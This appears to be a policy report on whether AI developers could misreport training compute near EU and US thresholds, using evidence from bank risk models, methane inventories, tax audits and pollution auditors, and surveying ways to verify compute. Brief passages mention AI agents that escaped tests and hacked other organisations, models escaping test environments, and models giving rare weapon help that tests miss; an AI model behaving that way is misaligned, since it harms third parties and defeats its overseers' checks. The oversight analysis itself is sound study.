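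Under-reporting seems to have worked. The share of companies with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the *declared* number passed 49. Labour inspectors didn't use the tax figure, but it was often the only one that unions and employees could see. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, describe the penalties for a false declaration as "in practice non-existent". With F at zero, the deterrence condition fails however small the saving.

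A cluster of compute figures just under 10^25 would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that developers were training smaller models or that they were counting in ways that lowered their totals, and telling which would require a second set of records. The Commission may never see such a cluster, because developers below the threshold don't send notifications. It would see only a shortage of models slightly above 10^25, which it could easily mistake for chance. Outside estimates wouldn't help much, because errors of a factor of two would spread the cluster across the threshold.

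*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates both kinds of clustering with 80 artificial firms that learn from experience and copy profitable competitors. Making a vague rule precise raised the share of firms whose real conduct was just within the limit from 36.7% to 41.1%. The share whose *measured* conduct was just within it rose from 28.1% to 40.3%. The costs and payoffs are invented, so the percentages don't predict anything about real companies. But in the simulation, a regulator who saw only the measurements would greatly overestimate how far the firms' behaviour had changed.

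The simulation also suggests a trade-off for California, whose criteria call for definitions that companies can easily apply to themselves. Companies that can easily locate a threshold can also more easily stop just below it. He tested a remedy that kept the expected number of audits the same but made their strictness partly random, and added a check on the harm that firms actually caused. The remedy reduced both clustering and harm. When He removed the harm check, nearly all the reduction in harm disappeared, while removing the randomness made little difference. If this carries over to AI, testing some models below the compute threshold would reduce harm more than making audits unpredictable.

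### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* (1975). A statistical relationship between interest rates and the demand for money had broken down in the early 1970s as British officials came to base policy on it. Goodhart concluded, half-jokingly, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

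The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which was that the relationship tends to collapse. Such a relationship may still last for years, and a regulator can use it in the meantime.

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several problems that have different remedies. One is *selection*, which occurs even if no developer reacts to the rule. Compute and capability are imperfectly correlated, so a compute threshold covers some models whose developers merely wasted compute and misses some from unusually efficient developers. A regulator would most regret missing the efficient developers' models, which a second measure, such as a short capability test, can find.

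Another is *drift*, in which the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling because developers want cheaper training. This would happen without any regulation, so it isn't strictly a case of Goodhart's law, which involves pressure on the measure. A threshold might speed up drift slightly by giving developers another reason to use less compute. The remedy is to keep updating the threshold.

Of these problems, only *deliberate manipulation* is a response to the rule, and the remedy depends on what the developer does. If it reports a false figure, the regulator needs better audits, because training compute is still as valid a proxy as before. If it switches to methods that the definition leaves out, the regulator needs a better definition, because an audit will confirm the figure. So far, drift is the best documented of these problems in AI. A regulator that blamed manipulation for every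 capable model below 10^26 operations would spend money on auditors when it should be revising the threshold.

### One number for two audiences

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. Capable models impress investors, customers and potential employees, and for years large training runs did too. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had overstated their use of AI.

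A regulator can discourage misreporting by making a company give the same figure to an audience that rewards a high number and one that penalises it, since any false figure will then hurt the company with one of them. Revenue is the best example among the current proxies. A developer that reported $490 million instead of $520 million to avoid the heavier state duties would also look smaller to its investors, and if it gave them the true figure, the two reports would contradict each other.

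Capability scores work in a similar way, because customers pay for capable models. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception. Few customers want a model that is good at designing pathogens, so a developer would lose little if its model underperformed on such a test.

Investors, like regulators, may now reward developers for reporting low training compute. In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators took it for the full cost of developing the model, and the following month Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Since then, developers have been able to boast about a low compute figure. If investors and regulators both reward low figures, neither group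 gives a developer a reason to correct one that is too low.

The check also fails if a developer sends the Commission one estimate through a confidential platform and privately tells investors another, because nobody outside the company can compare them. Publishing the figure sent to the Commission would fix this, but developers would object that it gives competitors useful information about their methods. Rounding the figure to the nearest power of ten would reveal much less, but would be too coarse to expose a developer that had halved its total.

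### Known cases

No regulator or court is publicly known to have established that a developer misreported its training compute. This is weak evidence of honesty, because there has been little opportunity to catch anyone. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for only four months, and the notifications it receives are confidential.

The Commission's most prominent inquiries so far concern AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, rather than misreported figures. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission may open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. On 6 December it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. California, New York and Illinois don't ask developers for a compute figure, so a developer has hardly any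 occasion to give them a false one.

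## What happened when other regulators relied on reported estimates

AI regulators have no proven case of misreported compute to learn from. But other regulators have relied on self-reported figures for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to check those figures against the true values. In banking, methane accounting and pollution control, the reported figures were much too low. Danish taxpayers reported one kind of income almost perfectly but hid a large part of another, and this difference helps explain the underreporting elsewhere.

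### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and partly with capital, which is its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, so regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

Before 2007, a German bank had to hold €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to an ordinary company without collateral, however safe the company was. New international rules, known as Basel II, let banks with approved risk models estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. At a probability of 0.38%, for example, it needed only €5.19 per €100.

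Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the estimates with what borrowers later did, using 2008–2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample had adopted the new approach, because building and certifying the models was expensive. But these 45 were mostly very large and made about half of the loans.

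On loans under the new rules, the banks' average estimate was 1.8%, while 2.6% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The table divides these loans into four groups of equal size, from the supposedly safest to the riskiest:

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate divided by reported probability | Capital required per €100, using reported figures | Capital required per €100, using actual defaults |
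|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The estimates were furthest off for the supposedly safest loans, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans they studied by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The supposedly safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that increase.

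### Telling misreporting from honest error

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, and for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others waiting for approval. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital requirements. Comparing the two can help show whether the banks were simply surprised by the financial crisis in the years after 2007.

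Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan already under the new rules and the other not yet under them. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. Yet for the same company in the same year, the estimate that determined a bank's capital was 22% to 29% lower than the one that didn't. A recession can't explain that gap, because it would affect both estimates equally.

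Bad models don't explain the errors well either. Supervisors approved the better models first, and the approved ones were slightly better at predicting which borrowers would default. The errors also matched banks' financial incentives. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year, and so did banks that earned more of their income from lending.

The interest rates that banks charged suggest that they knew more than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on loans still waiting to move to those rules, although they had reported the loans under the new rules as safer. A bank that believed its own estimates would presumably have charged less for the safer loans. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the register doesn't record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from companies'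 accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 observations.

None of this proves that anybody lied. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the estimates for its existing loans hardly changed, so the banks weren't simply lowering the numbers in old files. But in 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Much of what a bank knows about a borrower is a matter of judgement, such as how good the borrower's managers are. If a loan officer leaves a bad impression out of the model, the omission is very hard for a supervisor to find.

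A more innocent explanation is the *winner's curse*. Several banks estimate a company's risk, and the most optimistic one offers the best terms and gets the loan. Even if every bank is honest, each wins the loans whose risk it underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, though it fits badly with the higher interest rates. They don't allege fraud. Their results are strong evidence that the incentive distorted the estimates, but weaker evidence that the distortion was deliberate.

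The estimates failed because the banks had discretion over their models and supervisors couldn't follow how the banks used it. Some banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total. Supervisors examined each model separately, so they had too little data to notice a pattern that was obvious across all 45 banks. They also didn't see the interest rates.

### A forecast that meets the market every day

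Loans take years to go bad, but a bank learns its trading results every day. Banks report the risk of their trading as *value at risk* (VaR), usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators call a day with a larger loss an *exception*. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. If the bank takes more risk, its VaR should rise but its rate of exceptions should stay the same, which makes exceptions a good test of the reported figure.

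Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of these figures from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the overall figure combined years when the models were too cautious with a crisis in which they failed.

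To separate the effect of the crisis from that of the incentive to underreport, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank started a quarter with one standard deviation less equity than usual, it then had about 1.17 more exceptions. Under some simplifying assumptions, that corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting a low VaR, because it can hold less capital immediately and any penalty comes later, when raising money may be easier.

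But a bank's model could get worse as its capital runs down. The penalty rules offered a way to test this explanation. Regulators place banks in zones by their number of exceptions in the past year: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Green banks must hold capital based on three times their VaR. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises and the bank has to convince its supervisor that its model is sound. A bank that can still stay green therefore has a good reason to report cautiously, while one already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception. This incentive changes abruptly at the boundary between the zones, where there is no reason to expect a sudden change in the quality of the model.

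Banks on course to stay green had an average of 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for those heading for yellow. When Begley and colleagues looked only at banks near the boundary, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. This fits the incentive explanation, but the yellow group contained only 24 observations. Banks with more past exceptions may have somewhat worse models on average, which would account for part of the difference.

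The relationship between low capital and exceptions was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In that quarter, a one standard deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The weakest banks were giving regulators the least accurate figures at the time when regulators most needed to rely on them.

### Why AI risk has no equivalent of a trading loss

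Despite these failures, bank regulators can test reported estimates against actual losses, an advantage that AI regulators lack. Suppose a bank reports a VaR so low that its losses exceed it on 3% of days instead of 1%. Over a year of 250 trading days, it has about an 87% chance of at least five exceptions, enough to leave the green zone. A bank that reports accurately has about an 11% chance. The test is sometimes wrong, but it usually detects underreporting of this size within a year.

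Suppose an AI developer estimates the yearly chance that its models will cause a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The estimate implies a 99.9% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the true figure implies a 99% chance. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy from ten years without a catastrophe.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and could partly fill the gap. For example, developers could forecast how often their models will escape from test environments, and a regulator could compare the forecasts with the number of escapes. A developer that repeatedly forecast too few would deserve less trust when estimating larger risks. But nobody knows how closely the rate of small escapes tracks the chance of mass casualties, and a developer that predicts escapes well could still be bad at predicting mass casualties.

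Training compute is easier to check than risk because it has a true value that someone with the chip logs can calculate after the run. The banking results still apply quite well to the choices developers make when estimating it, such as the utilisation they assume or which operations they count. But a German bank could save capital by lowering its estimate for almost any loan, while a developer gains mainly when a lower compute figure takes a model below a threshold. A regulator with few staff could therefore look first at models close to a threshold.

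Bank regulators responded partly by giving banks less discretion. The later Basel III rules set a minimum for the default probabilities banks may use and limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models in 2017. The review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff, nearly three times as many as in the Commission's AI evaluation unit, even though supervisors had been approving this type of model for a decade.

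The Commission could easily copy the minimum by requiring any developer that hasn't measured its chips' utilisation to assume 60%, the top of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Most of these developers would then overreport their compute, and those near a threshold would have a reason to measure utilisation.

### Methane estimates that left out the largest leaks

Reported estimates can also be badly wrong when nobody has shaded them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't put a meter on every valve and tank in an industry with over 800,000 active onshore wells. Its national inventory of methane from oil and gas instead relies largely on multiplication:

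emissions = number of pieces of equipment × average emissions per piece

The average is called an *emission factor*. Many of the EPA's factors came from measurements made in the early 1990s.

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated national emissions from ground measurements of whole sites and checked the result against aircraft measurements over areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. The total for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane, around 60% more than the EPA's estimate. According to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*, the EPA later revised its 2015 figure downwards, which widened the gap to 70%. Most of the discrepancy came from production sites, where measured emissions were about twice the official estimate.

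Work on the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, helps to explain the shortfall. In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) simulated the emissions from every component on the field's production sites and added them up. The total was two-thirds of what whole-site measurements had found. Some routine operations release a lot of methane, but they happen less than a tenth as often as needed to explain the high readings. The remaining explanation was malfunctioning equipment, which a list of working components doesn't show.

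An average based on a small sample can miss rare, large leaks. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 sites each leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour, and the other ten each leak 200 because of a stuck hatch. The true average is about 3 kilograms. If researchers measure 50 sites at random, there is a 60% chance that they find none of the ten and report an average of 1 kilogram, a third of the true figure. If they find one, they will report about 5. The estimates are right on average over many surveys, but most individual surveys come out far too low. The method becomes biased if the researchers measure only equipment in good working order, or if operators fix the obvious leaks before letting them in.

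Later aerial surveys found even more concentrated leaks. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six regions. In 11 of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions. Across the six regions, about 3% of the gas produced escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. The escape rate ranged from 0.75% in one region to 9.6% in another, so a single national factor would have been wrong for almost every region.

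Aerial surveys measure a site for only a few seconds and miss small leaks, which Sherwin and colleagues had to add by simulation. The regions they surveyed produced 52% of the country's onshore oil but only 29% of its gas, so the threefold gap may not hold nationally. Still, site measurements and aerial surveys have different weaknesses, and both found much more methane than the inventory.

The emission factors were too low because they were old and left out malfunctions. An operator could count its equipment correctly, apply the official factors and still report far too little methane, and an auditor who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Better data could fix the method. In *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production*, Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the production estimate from newer measurements of individual components, and the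 result agreed with the site measurements to within the margin of error. Leaking equipment and storage tanks accounted for most of what the official inventory had missed.

### Where AI estimates can go stale

The factor of 6 in the compute formula won't go out of date the way an emission factor does, because it comes from counting the arithmetic in ordinary training rather than averaging old measurements. But the assumptions used with it can go out of date quickly. If a regulator had set a standard 1% allowance for everything after pretraining, based on the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, an honest developer applying it to DeepSeek-R1 a few months later would have underreported training compute by about a fifth. The error would grow as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute.

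Wrong assumptions can also make estimates too high, as happened when outsiders estimated Claude's training compute. A regulator could guard against errors in both directions by measuring a few training runs in detail each year and updating its standard assumptions to match.

The largest leaks resemble dangerous model behaviour more than they resemble errors in compute figures. A developer is unlikely to leave a large training run out of its compute total by accident, because the largest runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Dangerous behaviour can be rare enough for tests to miss. Suppose a model gives useful help with a weapon in one out of every 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If users then make a million attempts, the model will help about a hundred times. The tester's report would be honest and its average failure rate nearly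 right, but it would leave out the hundred cases that matter to a regulator concerned with catastrophes.

Testers can reduce this problem by searching for failures instead of sampling at random, as survey aircraft search for methane plumes. The aircraft's instruments detect methane whatever caused the leak, but testers have to think of what might make a model fail. A low failure rate may mean only that nobody tried the right kind of request.

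### Danish taxpayers and a second report

In Denmark, self-reporting works very well for most income but badly for the rest. Employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, and the authority puts these figures on the tax return before the taxpayer sees it. But usually only the taxpayer reports income from self-employment.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 people. They randomly chose half for thorough audits and did not audit the rest. Random selection matters because tax authorities normally audit people they already suspect, which makes evasion look more common than it is.

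The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported, and about 42% of the income that no one else had reported. Income without such reports made up only around 5% of the total, so total evasion was a little over 2% of income.

People who had both self-reported and third-party-reported income hid very little of the income that third parties reported, even when most of their income was self-reported. This suggests that Danes report their wages accurately mainly because they would be caught if they didn't, rather than because employees are more honest than self-employed people. The probability of detection in the deterrence condition is close to one for a missing salary and much lower for a missing cash payment.

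The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning of either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that others also reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Previous audits had affected reporting in the same way.

The 42% figure is probably too low, since even a thorough auditor can't find every cash payment. The figure for wages may also be too low, because a small employer and its worker can agree on cash and report nothing, leaving no employer report to check the worker's return against. Denmark also has unusually complete records, so the results may not hold in a country where more people work informally.

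The estimates were reliable because the second figure came from someone who kept separate records and had little to gain from the taxpayer's evasion. The authority also helped by comparing the two figures, which French officials failed to do with the companies that declared 49 employees.

For an AI developer that rents its chips, the cloud company is the closest equivalent to an employer. It bills by the hour, so it knows roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long. Its records don't show how much of that time was spent on training rather than on experiments or serving customers, so they would give an upper limit on training compute more often than an exact figure. Cloud companies have also invested heavily in some of the developers they supply, so they have more to gain from a report that favors the developer than an employer has from a worker's tax evasion.

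Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so, as with a self-employed person's income, there is no second report to check its figures against. Regulators should expect such figures to need more auditing, even if Google is as honest as everybody else. Denmark's results would support spending a small auditing budget on cases without a second report and comparing the two reports automatically in the others.

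### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

Hiring an auditor doesn't solve the problem if the auditor depends on the company it checks. In 1996, a court in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced compulsory pollution audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory had to hire a certified firm to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator could decertify auditors for false reports, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

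Everyone involved thought the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed the auditors' position in four ways:

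- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

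Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also made surprise checks at control plants. They found that 29% of the control auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, which looked more plausible than a perfect result. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new arrangement.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

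Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with independent auditors in a survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, where accurate reports carried the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped in its own right, but it doesn't come from random assignment. They also explain why the changes probably depend on one another. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a factory from paying for a good report on the side, and surprise checks would do less if lenient auditors could still attract more clients. Around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year. Two years is also too short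 to know whether factories would eventually have found ways to influence their new auditors.

### How much of Gujarat's solution AI regulators could use

The reports in Gujarat became reliable once auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing the factory and someone was checking their work. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. If the developers choose the auditors, negotiate their fees and decide whether to rehire them, they will recreate much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, however well qualified the auditors are. A central fund to pay auditors would be fairly easy to copy, since there are few large developers and all of them can afford a levy.

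Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from each year. Few organisations can examine a frontier training run, and many of their staff have worked for the developers or may want to. Random assignment wouldn't make auditors very independent if all the candidates hoped to work for the company being audited.

Repeating the measurements would also work better for some AI figures than for others. A second engineer can sample a factory's drain ten days later, from the same place with the same equipment, but a training run happens only once. A second auditor could recalculate the compute from saved logs, but would have to trust that the logs were complete. Questions such as whether a developer has adequately assessed catastrophic risk have no standard measurement, so two careful auditors could disagree without either being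 at fault. Paying auditors for accuracy would then be difficult, because a bonus for agreeing with a colleague could reward them just for giving the usual answer.

Honest reports led to cleaner air and water in Gujarat partly because the regulator often punished violations when it had evidence, and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. SB 53's fines are small enough that a large developer might save money by ignoring the law. California would learn more about such a developer from a better audit, but the developer might not change its behavior.

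## How outsiders can check a reported figure

Even an independent auditor needs something to compare a developer's figure with. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report. Developers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers already have much of the evidence needed in their records.

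Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the figure a developer has declared for a training run and finding runs the developer hasn't declared.

The costs in this table are rough judgements, except for reruns, which assume the earlier rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Evidence | What it can catch | Cost to the regulator | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware and architecture calculations | Mistakes and careless lies | A few days of an analyst's time | Model size, amount of training data, size of the cluster |
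| Training and chip logs | Wrong utilisation, missing stages of training | Weeks of skilled work | Training methods and failed experiments |
| Rerunning part of the training | Invented logs | About $140,000 in chip time for 1% of a run of 10^25 operations | Parameters, code and training data |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours that the developer left out | Low, since the invoices exist | Spending and the size of the cluster |
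| Electricity bills | Large amounts of unexplained computing | Low | How busy the data centre is |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Low, though the employee may pay heavily | Whatever the employee knows |
| Inspection | Hidden chips or records | Travel, expert staff and possibly a court case | Potentially everything on the site |

### Comparing the two calculations

The easiest check is to ask a developer for both the hardware-based and the architecture-based calculation of training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two as evidence that the developer had broken the rules, while a factor of two is normal. A tenfold test can expose an invented figure, but it is much too loose near a threshold, because a developer could report a quarter of its true compute and still pass.

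Both calculations also rely on numbers supplied by the developer. If it halves the number of tokens in one and the number of chip-hours in the other, both will give half the true figure. More detailed questions make this harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that a notification should describe the cluster for each stage of training, the expected utilisation and numerical precision, the expected rate of hardware failures, and the shortest and longest planned durations. A developer that wanted to halve its chip-hours would then have to invent a smaller cluster or a shorter run, and its cloud company would know that the description was false.

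### When the figure doesn't fit the chips

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 operations for a new model, 20% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The regulator obtains a cloud invoice, which shows that the developer rented 10,000 H100 chips for 50 days while it was building the model. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, those chips could have performed:

10,000 chips × 50 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 operations

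The declared figure is less than 19% of the operations the chips could have performed at full utilisation. At the typical utilisation of 20% to 60%, they would have performed between 8.6 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^25 operations, and most of that range is above the threshold.

The gap between the declared figure and the chips' capacity is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer misreported. Capacity only sets a maximum. A declared figure of 5 × 10^25 would be impossible because it exceeds that maximum, but a low figure is always possible because chips can stand idle or do other work.

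The regulator therefore asks for the training logs. They show that all 10,000 chips spent 23 days training the model at 40% utilisation, which comes to 7.9 × 10^24 operations. The developer counted that part correctly, so what matters is what the chips did for the other 27 days:

| Use of the other 27 days | Does it count towards 10^25? | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | No | 7.9 × 10^24 |
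| Experiments that the developer abandoned | No | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data for the model, at 25% utilisation | Yes | 1.4 × 10^25 |

All three explanations fit the invoice. If the chips were generating private data, even 9% utilisation would have taken the model past the threshold. The regulator can tell which explanation is true only from records of what each chip was running and where the output went, and those records also reveal the developer's experiments.

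### Logs, meters and reruns

Training software normally records how many tokens the model has processed and how fast. Developers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, so they can restart after a fault. An auditor can compare the logged token count with the declared one and check whether the dates of the logs and checkpoints match the invoices.

According to Ansari, H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and they offer little protection against a developer determined to cheat. Engineers have proposed adding a tamper-resistant meter to the chip. One design would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to deploy it widely. If they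 started now, regulators could rely on it between 2032 and 2034.

Ansari thinks such a meter should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the seals nuclear inspectors put on equipment. A determined government could probably break into any chip it owned, but doing so without leaving a trace would be harder.

An auditor can test a developer's training logs without new hardware by rerunning part of the training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements, several of which include this method. The auditor picks two checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result closely matches the second one. To pass this test with invented logs, a developer would need checkpoints that real training could produce. However, a rerun can't reveal a stage of training that the developer left out of the logs, and the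 auditor needs the model's parameters, code and data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

Google has tried a way around this problem for safety tests. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a double-blind audit of Google's Gemini model by AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. Both sides first approved the code. The encrypted questions and the model's parameters then went into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. This kept the questions from Google and the parameters from AVERI, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

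A regulator could probably use the same arrangement for compute. An agreed program would read the logs inside the enclave and release only the total. The enclave would show that the program had run correctly, but not that the developer had supplied every log.

### Cloud records and electricity bills

Besides chip-hours, cloud companies record which type of chip a customer uses and how much data passes between chips. Ansari rates these records as usable today. They can also help show what the chips were doing, because training has a distinctive pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, software that looked for such patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy.

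Even with that accuracy, most alarms can be false if training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so five out of six alarms will be false. A regulator could discard most of the false alarms by looking only at the largest jobs. A bigger concern is that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their training.

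The Commission would also have trouble getting the records. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support their declared figures. This would be cheap, and a developer that refused would attract attention, but the scheme would do little to check a company like Google that owns its data centres.

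An electricity bill is harder to dispute because the supplier has no part in training the model. A run of 10^25 operations uses about 8 gigawatt-hours under the assumptions used earlier for Llama. But converting electricity into operations requires a guess about the chips' efficiency, and a data centre may also use some of its electricity to serve customers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work, such as climate simulation, as AI training. Bills are therefore most useful for finding large discrepancies, such as a data centre that used ten times as much electricity as its declared work requires.

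### Finding a run that nobody declared

The search for an undeclared run usually begins with finding out who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so a cloud company could alert the regulator when a customer reached half of that. A customer that divided its work between four companies could stay below the alert threshold at each of them. Pretraining is awkward to split because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but generating synthetic data is easy to split.

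Regulators could also map large clusters. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have had to be reported, though it could perform 10^25 operations in a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that, without such a rule, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining chips, about 3.4 million, belong to small or unknown owners. It has identified the buildings for only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

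Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility half that size would take 19 months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but only two months to reach the European one, so satellite searches work much better for the American threshold. Better algorithms will make these searches less useful for both thresholds, because a dangerous model will need fewer chips.

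For ordinary enforcement, the Commission can more easily start with the model itself, because a company can hide its data centre but has to make the model available to sell it in Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest testing the model and using scaling laws to estimate how much compute its training probably took. This method relies on the link between compute and capability, so it becomes less accurate as that link weakens. Outsiders who overestimated Claude's training compute had a similar difficulty. A surprisingly good score is therefore a reason to question the developer, but only weak evidence that the developer lied.

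Employees can sometimes supply evidence missing from the records, such as a message telling engineers to leave a training stage out of the total. Such evidence matters most in disputes over whether an estimate was the developer's best judgement. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. It is less clear how well the directive protects engineers in San Francisco, where many of the people who know the true figures work.

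### What regulators can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if the provider says its model is below 10^25 FLOP. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't cooperate.

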